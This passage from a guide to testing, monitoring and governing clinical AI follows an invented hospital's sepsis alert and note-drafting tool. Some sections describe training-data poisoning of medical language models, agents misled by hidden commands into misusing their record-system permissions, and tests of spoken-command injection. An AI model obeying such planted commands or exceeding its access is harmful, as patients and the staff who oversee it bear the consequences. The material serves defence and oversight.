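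### Invented and missing facts

OWASP's category of misinformation includes false statements that look credible. A drafted note might record an examination that never happened or a symptom the patient denied. Asgari and colleagues published a study of such errors in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. Clinicians checked 12,999 sentences that a language model wrote from consultation transcripts and found that 1.47% contained invented information. The model also left out 3.45% of the transcript sentences that belonged in the notes. Several of the researchers worked for Tortus, which sells a note-drafting tool.

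A low error rate per sentence can still mean that many notes contain errors. If errors occurred independently at the rate the researchers found, about 45% of 40-sentence notes would contain at least one invented statement. Real errors probably cluster, which would lower that share, and many are harmless. The researchers also found that changing the prompts reduced errors, so one product's rate is a poor guide to another's.

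Omissions are harder to catch than made-up details, because the doctor has to remember what is missing. The hypothetical hospital could have clinicians compare 100 drafts with their recordings and count the serious omissions and made-up details. If they found none, the true rate could still be as high as about 3% of notes, at the usual 95% confidence level. The hospital could also ask for allergies and current drugs to be checked automatically against the patient's record, as the guide advises cross-checking important outputs.

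### Tampered training data

Poisoning is an attack on a model's training data. In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of the text in a training set with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors, but scored as well on standard tests as models trained on the unaltered text. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) covers a related danger, in which an attacker alters a finished model by training it further.

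A hospital can't inspect a hosted model for such tampering, so in practice it relies on the doctor's review for protection. Poisoning is probably less dangerous in a note-drafter than in a chatbot that gives advice, because the facts in a note should come from the conversation, not the model's training.

### AI agents as possible insiders

An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as opening records or placing orders, instead of only producing text. The task group wants hospitals to treat agents as a new category of insider, because a hospital's outer defences keep out people who have no login, but an agent already has one. If a hidden command misleads the agent, its actions appear in the record system as permitted actions by a permitted user. The guide compares an agent that has excessive permissions and can access patient records to a compromised member of staff.

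The comparison between an AI agent and an employee is imperfect, because an agent can do harm without a grudge or a bribe and can work through thousands of records in the time an employee takes to read one. Both differences are reasons to set tighter limits on agents.

The invented note-drafter isn't an agent in this sense while it only returns a draft. It would become one if the vendor added a feature that ordered the blood tests a doctor mentioned aloud. The guide's rules would then mean roughly this:

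- The agent has its own account, so the logs show what it did and what the doctor did.
- It can read only the current patient's record, and only during the visit.
- It can suggest an order or a change of medication, but a doctor must confirm each one.
- IT staff protect its password or key as strictly as an administrator's.
- The hospital records its normal behaviour, so that unusual behaviour stands out.

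For example, at a clinic where 30 doctors each see 20 patients a day, the agent would open about 600 records a day, nearly all during clinic hours. If it opened 5,000 one night, an alarm should sound.

These limits work even when nobody can make the model itself reliable. In OWASP's announcement, Steve Wilson, the list's founder, advises assuming that AI "will sometimes fail or be fooled" and controlling what it can access and do. Michael Bargury of Zenity, a company that supports the project, also says in the announcement that excessive agency is the risk for which expert opinion most clearly matches incident records.

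### The test environment and security tests

The Health Sector Coordinating Council wants products to run first in a test environment, a copy of the hospital's systems that cannot affect patients. But in an appendix on quality assurance, it lets the hospital weigh the cost of a duplicate system against the product's risk. A small hospital could use a test account from the note-drafting vendor, made-up patients, and the practice copy of its record system if it has one. The hospital should get the vendor to confirm that the test account runs the same model version as the live product.

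Many useful checks are simple, such as whether the draft reaches the right chart when two patients share a name, what happens if the connection drops halfway through a visit, and whether IT staff can turn the tool off and restore the previous setup. For the sepsis alert, testers can enter a temperature in Celsius where the model requires Fahrenheit, or leave out a blood count, and see whether anyone gets a warning.

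Security staff then check encryption, logins, access rights and logs, and scan the connected system for known flaws. Under the guide, the need for a full penetration test, in which experts try to break in, depends on the level of risk. For the Medium-rated note-drafter, a recent test summary from the vendor may be enough if the hospital checks its own connections.

Testers use the threat model as a checklist for the AI tests. They try spoken commands and confirm that the software treats the model's output as untrusted. Until the doctor has reviewed a draft, it should stay in a separate area and other software shouldn't act on it. The guide's sample policy forbids staff from prompting an AI tool "maliciously", so the hospital should authorise the testers in writing and get the vendor's permission.

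### The Epic sepsis model

Phase 3 also calls for clinical validation on local data. The best-known argument for it is the record of the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic released in 2018 and hundreds of hospitals adopted.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random patient who develops sepsis higher than one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The product's fact sheet had given an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis,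 as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

Epic disputed the study, and much of the disagreement was over which cases and alerts to count. A researcher quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but objected that it identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered imprecise. The Michigan team also didn't count alerts that came after a clinician had acted, since those could no longer help.

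Results also differed between hospitals. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis cases, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that the AUC in published tests of this first version ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.83.

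Epic released a second version in 2022 that hospitals can adjust using their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. The new version was better at every site, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. But when the researchers set the new version to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

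The cutoff score needed to catch that 60% ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, on a scale of 0 to 100. If Michigan had used Emory's cutoff, it would have missed many more cases. All four systems had adjusted the model beforehand, so the study can't show how the model performs without adjustment. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations still used the first version, so a hospital with Epic's alert should find out which version it has.

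Clinicians in that study could see the alerts, which might have led them to order the tests and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis. This could have made the model look more accurate than it was. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided this problem with a silent test, in which the second version scored patients at nine hospitals for more than five months without showing anyone the results.

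Across 198,494 visits, the model's AUC was 0.89, 0.94 or 0.85, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis the researchers used. The 0.89 figure fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before a doctor ordered a lactate test, which is often an early sign that someone suspects sepsis. The model was less accurate when a warning would have been most useful. To compare its own results with a vendor's, a hospital needs to know which definition of sepsis the vendor used and at what point it stopped counting scores.

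### How many patients a local test needs

Suppose the vendor of the invented hospital's sepsis alert claims a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it catches 90% of cases. The hospital reviews past patients and finds 50 who developed sepsis. The alert caught 40 of them in time, or 80%.

With only 50 cases, luck could account for part of the difference. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty, gives a range of plausible values for the true sensitivity. With *p* = 0.8, *n* = 50 and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the calculation is:

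(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*) = (0.838 ± 0.117) ÷ 1.077

The resulting range is about 67% to 89%. The vendor's figure of 90% is just above it, so the hospital has reason to doubt that the claim holds for its patients. But the evidence is weak, because the range would have included 90% if the alert had caught 41 patients.

If 5% of inpatients develop sepsis, the hospital has to review about 1,000 patients to find 50 cases, which is three months of admissions at 4,000 a year. It would need roughly 250 cases, or 5,000 patients, to narrow the range to about five percentage points either side of 80%.

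Some hospitals would need far more visits. The two smallest hospitals in Dutta and colleagues' study were critical access hospitals, a federal category for small, mostly rural hospitals. Only 102 of their 11,215 visits (0.9%) involved sepsis, counting emergency visits that didn't lead to admission. At that rate, finding 50 cases would take about 5,500 visits.

To find the missed cases, the reviewers must look for sepsis among patients who had no alert. They also need to count false alarms. If the alert wrongly flagged 20% of the 950 patients without sepsis, nurses would have responded to 190 false alarms and 40 true ones, so about one in six flagged patients would have had sepsis. A vendor can raise sensitivity by lowering the alert's threshold, but nurses then get more false alarms and may start to ignore the alerts.

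The High tier also requires a bias assessment, and 50 cases are too few for that. If 25 of the patients were women and the alert caught 20 of them, the range for women would run from 61% to 91%, so the test would reveal only a large difference between men and women.

### What a small hospital can do instead

The easiest way to get more cases is to look further back. Two years of records at the hypothetical hospital would contain about 400 cases, which would be usable if the record system kept the old scores and the vendor didn't change the model in that time.

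Several hospitals can also pool their results. In Wong, Currey and colleagues' study, each health system analysed its own data and shared only the results, not patient records. Five small hospitals could do the same with a spreadsheet and an agreed definition of sepsis. If the alert caught 40 of 50 cases at each hospital, the range for the pooled result would be about 75% to 84%, which is much stronger evidence against the 90% claim. They should still check each hospital's figures, because a good average can hide one hospital where the alert works badly.

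*Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*, a precedent for shared validation that includes small sites, tested a different warning score on 13,737 patients at eight Midwestern hospitals, some of them rural. The Health Sector Coordinating Council encourages organisations to share strategies but provides no programme for shared validation, so hospitals would have to organise it through a state association, a purchasing group or their vendor's user group. They would also need contracts that let them disclose test results.

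A hospital that can't join such a group could start with published results from similar hospitals. In Dutta and colleagues' study, the model had an AUC of 0.89 at the critical access hospitals, the same as overall, but that figure is based on only 102 cases. Results from other hospitals can't show whether the software reads the local laboratory's data correctly, so the hospital should also follow a few dozen of its own patients through the system by hand.

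### Privacy assessment

The guide places the privacy impact assessment after testing. The assessment records where patient data goes, what could go wrong and which controls apply. The invented hospital should finish it before anyone records a real patient, because a pilot, like full use, sends PHI to the vendor. Some states also require everyone in a conversation to agree to a recording.

In Phase 3, the task group lets each organisation decide how much to tell patients, with more openness for high-risk uses. Its sample policy is stricter, and staff at a hospital that has adopted it must disclose any use of AI. For the note-drafter, the doctor could explain the tool at the start of the visit and offer to turn it off.

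### Phased release and sign-off

The guide suggests releasing the product in stages, first to a few pilot users, then to one department, and then more widely. The invented hospital might start with three doctors for two weeks, compare a sample of their drafts with the recordings, and fix any problems before adding ten more doctors. A new version of the sepsis alert could first run without showing alerts to nurses, who would continue to use the old version.

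The pilot should also test how well doctors review the notes, because a doctor can click "sign" without reading one. If the doctors agree, the hospital could plant a few errors in practice drafts and count how many they catch. Staff training before this stage should cover the errors to look for.

The task group requires a formal sign-off and wants the threat model's findings to count towards it, but leaves the approval criteria to each organisation. The hospital should write its own before testing starts, when nobody yet has a result to defend. These could be the criteria for the note-drafter:

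| Check | What should stop the release |
|---|---|
| Patient data | A company receives PHI without the BAA it needs, or one patient's details appear in another's note |
| Spoken commands | A remark changes a drug, dose or allergy in the draft |
| Permissions | The tool can open other patients' records, or can file a note or place an order without a doctor's approval |
| Accuracy | Serious errors exceed the limit set before the test |
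| Doctors' review | Doctors often sign practice drafts that contain planted errors |
| Shutdown | Staff can't turn the tool off and return to their old method |

The guide makes the "business owner", usually the head of the department that asked for the tool, both responsible and accountable for validation. This means the person who wants the tool also has to look for reasons to reject it, so someone outside that department should make the final decision.

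The sepsis alert needs a different decision because it is already in use. Its sensitivity of 80% is below the vendor's claim, but switching it off could delay treatment. The hospital could keep the alert for now and tell nurses that it missed 10 of 50 cases, so they keep doing their own checks. It could then ask the vendor to explain the shortfall, and test a lower threshold on the same records to see how many more cases the alert would catch and how many more false alarms it would cause.

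## Monitoring the product and checking each update

The invented hospital now has test results for both its products, but those results will go out of date. Phase 4 of the guide runs from a product's release until the hospital stops using it, and the Health Sector Coordinating Council calls this phase the longest and most resource-intensive part of an AI product's life. The hospital has to watch for gradual declines in each product's performance and check every update.

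### What to measure

Phase 4 lists measures for AI products in general. For its own two products, the invented hospital might choose these:

| Measure | Sepsis alert | Note-drafting tool |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of sepsis cases the alert caught in time | Serious omissions in a sample of drafts compared with recordings |
| False alarms | Share of alerts for patients without sepsis | Invented statements in the same sample |
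| Overrides | Share of alerts that nurses dismissed | How much doctors changed before signing |
| Patient groups | The first two results by age, sex, race and ethnicity | Errors by the patient's accent or first language |
| Speed and use | Time from alert to a nurse's response | Share of visits that doctors recorded |

The guide's list of patient groups includes socioeconomic status but not language or accent, which probably matter more for a tool that transcribes speech.

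Missed cases are the hardest to count. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026), a paper on X-ray software in the UK, suggests that radiologists could read a random sample of the images the AI marked as normal. Sepsis is too rare for a small random sample to work, so the hospital could instead start with the patients whose final diagnosis was sepsis and count those who had no alert.

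Overrides are easy to count, but the count doesn't show why they happened. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* (2026) lists frequent overrides among its warning signs. But a nurse may dismiss a sepsis alert because it is wrong, because a doctor has already started antibiotics, or because she has had nine false alarms that night and no longer reads the alerts. A low rate isn't necessarily reassuring either. If doctors start changing fewer words in the drafted notes, the drafts may have improved, or the doctors may have stopped reading them. When the rate changes, somebody has to review a sample of cases to find out why.

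Clinicians change patients' outcomes by acting on the alert, so outcomes are a less objective measure than they seem. If an alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics that stop an infection before it becomes sepsis, the record shows no sepsis, and a simple count would treat the useful alert as a false alarm. The opposite error is possible if an alert prompts the tests that identify sepsis, as may have happened in the Epic study at four health systems. A clinician could reduce both errors by judging each case from what was in the record when the alert went off.

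### Why performance drifts

Data drift and concept drift need different responses. Data drift would occur if a nursing home opened near the invented hospital and the average inpatient became much older. Older patients with sepsis often have no fever, so the alert would miss more cases. The hospital could detect this change without knowing who had sepsis, by comparing the model's input data (ages, temperatures and blood results) with last year's. It could then tell nurses to take extra care with patients over 80.

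Concept drift can occur if, for example, the surgical wards start giving every patient regular acetaminophen, which lowers fever. A normal temperature is then much weaker evidence that a patient has no infection, but the model still gives it the same weight as before. Although the patients are the same, the relation between temperature and sepsis has changed, so the vendor may have to retrain the model. To confirm the drift, the hospital has to find out which patients developed sepsis.

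New equipment can have a similar effect. The interview study *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (2025) lists switching laboratory hardware among the changes that can make a model's predictions fail. A laboratory knows when it replaces an analyser, so it can warn whoever monitors the alert.

### How long a decline can stay hidden

Suppose a larger hospital uses the same sepsis alert. It gets 200 alerts a month, each for a different patient, and 30% of them are correct. Then the alert gets worse, and only 25% are correct.

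By convention, a test should have an 80% chance of detecting a real change (its power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The number of alerts the hospital must review is then:

(1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70) + 0.84 × √(0.25 × 0.75))² ÷ (0.30 − 0.25)² ≈ 640

The 1.96 comes from the two-sided 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. At 200 a month, collecting 640 alerts takes just over three months. A larger decline takes fewer alerts to detect, about 150 for a fall to 20%. The formula assumes the hospital knows the original 30% exactly. If it has to estimate that figure from past alerts, it needs about 1,250 alerts from before the change and another 1,250 from after it.

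The guide calls for dashboards and for monthly or quarterly reports, but a single month is too short to detect this change reliably. Even if the alert hadn't changed, chance alone would keep the monthly figure between about 24% and 36% in 19 months out of 20. A month at the new rate of 25% would often fall inside that range, so the hospital would have only about a one-in-three chance of noticing. Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A hospital that tested one measure for each of 20 products every month would get about 12 a year, even if every product worked as well as before.

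A dashboard could instead show the last three or six months together, with the number of cases and the range of plausible values. Another option is a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which adds up small shortfalls. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026) describes other researchers' use of CUSUM to monitor clinical AI. The larger hospital, which expects 60 correct alerts a month, could keep a running total of how far each month falls below 55. A month above 55 would reduce the total, but never below zero. Three months with 50 correct alerts each would bring the total to 15, at which point staff might investigate. One month with 48 would bring it to 7, and two normal months would return it to zero.

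Small patient groups are much harder to monitor. If one ethnic group accounts for a tenth of the alerts, collecting 640 alerts for that group takes 32 months, and the vendor may have changed the model several times by then. The original 100-bed hospital has this problem even with all its patients combined, because it has only about 200 sepsis cases a year. If the alert catches 160 of them and 30% of alerts are correct, it goes off about 44 times a month, so collecting 640 alerts takes more than 14 months. Five such hospitals could pool their alerts and collect 640 in about three months. The FAMOS study examined a shared monitoring service, but only in a computer simulation.

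Somebody also has to decide whether each alert was correct. At ten minutes each, reviewing 200 alerts takes 33 hours a month. If the larger hospital reviewed a random 50 instead, it would spend about eight hours a month but would take 13 months to detect the fall to 25%.

### When a result crosses the threshold

The guide tells organisations to set thresholds for acceptable performance and to revalidate a product that crosses one, but it gives no numbers. A hospital therefore has to decide in advance how large a decline would matter to patients. For a sepsis alert, it might investigate if fewer than 25% of the alerts in the past six months were correct, or if the product caught fewer than 70% of sepsis cases. It should also review any sepsis death where there was no alert, without waiting for the statistics.

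A result below the threshold doesn't prove the model has got worse. Suppose the share of inpatients with sepsis falls from 5% to 4%. If the alert catches the same proportion of cases and wrongly flags the same proportion of other patients, the share of correct alerts will fall from 30% to about 25% because there are fewer cases to find. Staff should check for a change in the share of patients with sepsis first, and also for a broken data feed, new laboratory equipment or a recent update.

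If none of these explains the decline, the hospital has to decide what to do about the product. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* (2026) lists review, recalibration, retraining, restriction and withdrawal as options, depending on the risk. In the acetaminophen example, the hospital could turn off the alert on the surgical wards until the vendor has retrained the model. The hospital should be wary of a vendor that only raises the score needed for an alert, because the alert would then miss more cases.

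### How hospitals monitor AI now

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) found that 79% of US hospitals using predictive AI reported evaluating or monitoring models after launch in 2024, and 58% did so for all or most of their models. Another 18% didn't know whether they did. Because the question combined evaluation with monitoring, a hospital that checked a model once after launch could count the same as one that checks it every week.

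*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes existing monitoring as often manual, sporadic and reactive. It cites a review that found only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after launch. The paper argues for statistical tests that need few reviewed cases, which would be especially useful to a small hospital.

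Evidence of drift can be hard to interpret. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (2026) describes a COVID-19 diagnostic model whose AUC stayed at about 0.70 over the 19 weeks after launch but ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 across shorter periods within that time. Differences of that size may be drift, but they can also be due to chance if each period has few cases.

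Hospitals can't rely on the FDA to notice a slow decline in an AI product's performance. According to *AEGIS* (2026), a paper on governing medical AI after it goes on sale, the agency's adverse event database can't capture such a decline because it isn't a reportable event.

### An update, step by step

Suppose the note-drafting vendor announces that it will move to a new version of its language model. Following Phase 4 and Appendix I, the invented hospital would do roughly this:

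1. IT staff read the release notes, which the contract should require in advance, and decide how much testing the update needs.
2. They install the new version in a test copy, or ask the vendor to do so.
3. They check that the tool still works with the record system and that each draft reaches the right chart.
4. They compare the security and privacy settings with a saved list of the correct ones.
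5. Clinicians run the same practice recordings as last time, compare the drafts, and read the vendor's own test results.
6. The head of the department that uses the tool and the IT department approve the release.
7. The new version goes live at a quiet time.
8. IT staff immediately check the settings again, repeat a few tests, and watch for problems over the following days.

Appendix I allows a hospital to do little or no testing of its own, depending on the product's complexity and function and the hospital's risk tolerance. But it calls checking the settings after every update "non-negotiable".

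A change of language model deserves the full sequence of checks, even when the vendor expects an improvement. In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) tested seven versions of Hyperscribe, a note-drafting tool from Canvas Medical, where several of the researchers work. Clinicians wrote scoring criteria for 823 cases. The median score stayed at about 84% after the vendor's early changes to prompts and data formats, then rose to about 95% when the vendor switched to newer language models. This shows that new models from a supplier can change the notes more than a vendor's own revisions do.

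The study also reports actual costs, which few sources do. Twenty clinicians spent 919 hours on the criteria, including their training, and the computing cost about $3,600 for each version tested. A small hospital can use fewer cases than the study's 823. The clinicians took about 18 minutes to write each set of criteria, so the invented hospital could write criteria for 50 recordings in about 15 hours and reuse them for every update.

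### Settings that return to their defaults

Appendix I warns that major software and AI vendors reset some customised settings to their defaults during major updates. It doesn't name the vendors or state how often this happens, but checking the settings takes little effort compared with the harm a reset could do.

Suppose IT staff at the invented hospital have turned off the note-drafter's billing-code suggestions, set it to delete recordings after seven days, and required a second login step. An update could turn the suggestions back on, keep recordings for a year, and remove the second login step. The notes would look the same, so doctors might not report a problem.

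The test copy may not reveal the reset because its settings can differ from the live product's, so staff need to check the live settings again after release. The live product is exposed until they correct any resets. If the update arrives at 11 p.m. on a Friday and IT staff check it at 8 a.m. on Monday, the product is exposed for 57 hours.

The guide tells organisations to plan for the exposed period but doesn't give a plan. The hospital could keep doctors from using the note-drafter until somebody has checked its settings, since they can type their own notes for an hour. Turning off the sepsis alert would be riskier, so IT staff should be on duty when its update goes live.

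### The load of frequent updates

A hospital with 20 AI products that each get a monthly update has 240 updates to check a year, or nearly one every working day. If each check takes two hours, the total is 480 hours a year, almost a quarter of a full-time job. Staff would have to compare the settings twice for each update, once in the test copy and once after release, or 480 times a year.

The task group recommends automating as much of this as possible. A script could compare the current settings with the saved list in seconds, but only if the vendor lets customers export those settings. The hospital can also save time by reserving full performance tests for High and Critical products and for any change of model. If vendors agreed to combine ordinary changes into quarterly releases, the 240 updates would fall to 80, plus any urgent security patches.

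### Changes the FDA authorises in advance

Some medical devices have a predetermined change control plan, in which the maker describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them, and their benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan when it authorises the device, and the maker can then make those changes without a new application.

The guide's reference list includes a 2023 draft of the FDA's advice on predetermined change control plans. The agency issued a final version in December 2024 and another in August 2025, which Brown and Szewczyk (2025) summarise in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. The August version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is the one to use.

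FDA's 2024 version of the same guidance gives the example of software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The maker's plan lets it retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as sensitivity stays within a set margin. If the retrained model could also predict instability before it began, the maker would need a new application to claim this. A real example is Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a lung disease. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, an update under its plan had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original.

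Few devices have such a plan. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that researchers found one for 43 of the 794 AI devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. Most of those plans explained how the maker would notify users. Of the plans that did, 70% used changes to the labelling or instructions and only 18% used release notes, so a hospital that waits for release notes could miss an authorised change.

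A plan also doesn't replace testing on the hospital's own patients. The note-drafter isn't a medical device, so it wouldn't have a plan. The sepsis alert could have one only if the FDA had authorised it.

### Whether a hospital can refuse an update

The guide's procedure assumes the hospital decides when an update goes live. This is usually true of software on the hospital's own servers, although a hospital that keeps refusing updates may lose the vendor's support and leave security flaws unpatched. But the vendor of a shared cloud service is unlikely to keep an old version running for one small hospital.

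The FDA's advice gives hospitals little help with this. The 2024 version includes a question for makers about whether users can opt out of an update, but it is one of many in a non-binding list that applies only to medical devices.

Some vendors may still let customers choose when to take an update. The note-drafting vendor could release the new version to volunteers first and let other customers wait two weeks, or keep the old language model available until its supplier retires it. The sepsis alert is part of the record system, so the hospital might not be able to delay a new version of it without delaying the rest of the update, including security fixes.

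If the hospital can't delay an update or test it beforehand, it can test it on the day of release. Staff could run the practice recordings before the first clinic and turn the note-drafter off if a drug or dose is wrong. They could also repeat the test every week, running each recording several times, to look for changes the vendor didn't announce.

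## Responding to failures and retiring the product

If the weekly practice recordings show a fault in the note-drafter, the invented hospital has to decide how serious it is, what to switch off and whom to tell. Phase 5 of the guide covers these decisions. The Health Sector Coordinating Council expects AI incidents even at organisations that test and monitor carefully, and it wants them to have a written response plan before a product goes live.

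### Detecting and classifying an incident

The guide's scenarios fall into roughly four types. The examples here are invented.

| Type | Example | Likely first sign |
|---|---|---|
| Security breach | An attacker uses a stolen password to download consultation transcripts | Unusual entries in the access logs |
| Model failure | The sepsis alert stops going off for patients on one ward | A nurse's report |
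| Biased output | The note-drafter makes more errors for patients with a strong accent | A comparison of errors by patient group |
| Corrupted data | A faulty connection sends the alert yesterday's temperatures | A check of the input data |

Security software would probably catch only the breach. But the guide's table of responsibilities gives detection and classification to security and IT operations staff and doesn't list clinical leaders even as people to consult. A security analyst can't judge how dangerous a missing allergy is, so the hospital should add a doctor or pharmacist to the group that classifies incidents.

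The severity of an incident depends on harm to patients, exposure of PHI, disruption, legal consequences and damage to the organisation's reputation. Potential harm counts as well as actual harm, so failing to list an allergy can be a severe incident even if a pharmacist catches the omission before the patient takes the drug.

### Limiting the tool or switching it off

The guide recommends a graduated response: limiting the number of requests, restricting what goes into or comes out of the model, removing some of its capabilities, and finally shutting it down. If someone were attacking a patient chatbot, the hospital could slow requests from the suspicious account, then block questions about medical records, then disconnect the chatbot from the record system, and shut it down only if the attack continued.

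These steps suit an attack better than an inaccurate model. If the note-drafter is leaving out allergies, limiting it to half the usual visits would halve the number of faulty notes, but each one would be as dangerous as before. In that case, the hospital should go straight to shutdown. Phase 5 allows this because it calls for suspending a system when the risk of harm outweighs the benefit.

Each step needs a plan for continuing care. Without the note-drafter, doctors type their notes and clinics run a little late. Nurses without the sepsis alert have to check every patient at set times, which staff who joined after the alert was introduced may never have done. Geller (2026), in *Healthcare sector faces persistent supply-chain security, identity management challenges*, describes a report's call for doctors and nurses to train for cyberattacks as firefighters train for major blazes. The hospital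 could practise on one ward, with the alert still running but visible only to a supervisor.

### Missing allergies, hour by hour

In this invented incident, the note-drafting vendor changes its language model without telling customers. The new model treats allergies as old history and often leaves them out. Doctors at the hospital record about 300 visits a day.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday, 11 p.m. | The vendor switches to the new model. Its automated tests check only that each draft has the usual headings, so they pass. |
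| Tuesday, noon | The model provider shuts down the old version, on a date it announced two months earlier. |
| Wednesday, 9:40 a.m. | A pharmacist phones a doctor about a prescription for amoxicillin, a type of penicillin. The patient has just told her that penicillin gives him hives. He told the doctor on Tuesday, but the note doesn't mention it. |
| 10 a.m. | The doctor reports the omission. A head nurse compares five other drafts with their recordings and finds two more missing allergies. |
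| 10:20 a.m. | IT staff turn the tool off, stop the automatic deletion of recordings and call the vendor. Doctors type their notes. |
| 10:50 a.m. | The vendor confirms Monday's change. The hospital asks for the old model back, and the vendor replies that it no longer has access to it. |
| 11 a.m. | Three reviewers start checking the 360 notes from visits since the change. |
| 12:30 p.m. | They finish the 90 notes for patients who got a new prescription. Six lack an allergy, including the one the pharmacist caught. None of the other five patients got a drug that could trigger their allergy. |
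| 5 p.m. | They finish the other 270 notes and find 18 more omissions. |
| Friday | The vendor supplies new instructions for the model, and the hospital begins testing. |
| Next Monday | Three doctors start using the tool again. |

The reviewers begin with patients who have new prescriptions because those patients could be harmed soonest. They can't spot an omission from the note alone, so they search each transcript for words such as "allergic", "rash" and "penicillin", read the surrounding sentences and compare them with the note. At three minutes each, the 360 notes take 18 hours of work.

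The doctors then correct the signed notes and add the allergies to each patient's separate allergy list, which the hospital's prescribing software uses for its warnings. If a faulty note has already gone to another clinic with a referral, somebody has to call that clinic too.

If the hospital had discovered the fault after three weeks, with clinics open five days a week, the reviewers would have had 4,500 notes to check, or 225 hours of work. Most of the recordings would also have been gone, because the hospital's privacy setting deletes them after seven days. A longer retention period would make such a review easier but would expose more PHI in a breach. The hospital could keep the short period and use the weekly practice recordings to find faults sooner.

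### Why rollback can fail

A software company usually keeps old versions of its program and can reinstall one if an update fails. The guide asks AI vendors for the same ability, and sample clause 3 requires them to support it. The note-drafting vendor could restore its own code and the old instructions it gave the model. But the model runs on the provider's computers, and according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, requests to a retired model fail.

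Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, and hopes to make past models available again at some point, but that wouldn't help the hospital on Wednesday morning. OpenAI sometimes offers dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date, but the vendor would have to arrange this with OpenAI's sales team.

The vendor has three other options. It can rewrite its instructions to the new model, as in the example, switch to another model that the provider still runs, or move to a different provider, which must sign a BAA before it receives any PHI. All three take time to test. Before signing the contract, the hospital could ask which model the vendor would fall back on and when the vendor last tested it.

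A vendor can also change models without meaning to. Google Cloud's *Model versions and lifecycle* describes aliases, which are names that automatically point to the latest stable version of a model. A vendor that uses an alias gets the new version as soon as the alias moves. The vendor can instead use the name of a fixed version, which stays the same until the provider retires it.

Rolling back the sepsis alert is easier if the record-system vendor owns the model and has kept the old version. The guide still calls for a shortened revalidation in the hospital's current environment. For example, if the laboratory has started reporting a blood test in different units since the update, the old version could misread every result.

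### Proof that the tool can go back into use

Sample clause 15 requires the vendor to provide a root cause report after a Critical or High severity incident, along with evidence that it has fixed the weaknesses, an updated security risk assessment and a signed statement from its security chief. If an attacker may have compromised the vendor's own systems, the vendor must also have an independent penetration test.

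Most of this evidence is about security. The note-drafter could pass a penetration test and still omit allergies, so the hospital needs to test specifically for omitted allergies. Staff could make 60 practice recordings in which the patient mentions an allergy. If all 60 drafts include it, the true omission rate is probably below 5%, because a tool with a 5% rate would pass only about one time in 20 (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). To show that the rate is probably below 1%, the hospital would need about 300 recordings without an omission.

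A 5% omission rate would still be too high if the note were the only place doctors recorded allergies. Doctors could enter each new allergy in the patient's allergy list themselves, whatever the tool writes. The hospital should also test the rest of the note, since instructions that make the model include allergies could make it leave out something else.

### What a hospital must report

The guide refers organisations to Part 803 of the FDA's regulations and to the health department's rules on breaches, but it doesn't explain when either applies.

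Part 803 covers only medical devices. If a device may have caused or contributed to a patient's death, the hospital must report this to the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days of learning of it. It must report a serious injury within the same period, either to the manufacturer or, if it doesn't know who the manufacturer is, to the FDA. A hospital may report a malfunction that hurt nobody, but doesn't have to. The manufacturer must report such a malfunction if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury.

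A hospital must report breaches of unsecured PHI to the health department. If a breach affects 500 or more people, the hospital must report it without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovery. For smaller breaches, it has until 60 days after the end of the calendar year. If a breach affects more than 500 residents of one state, the hospital must also tell the news media there.

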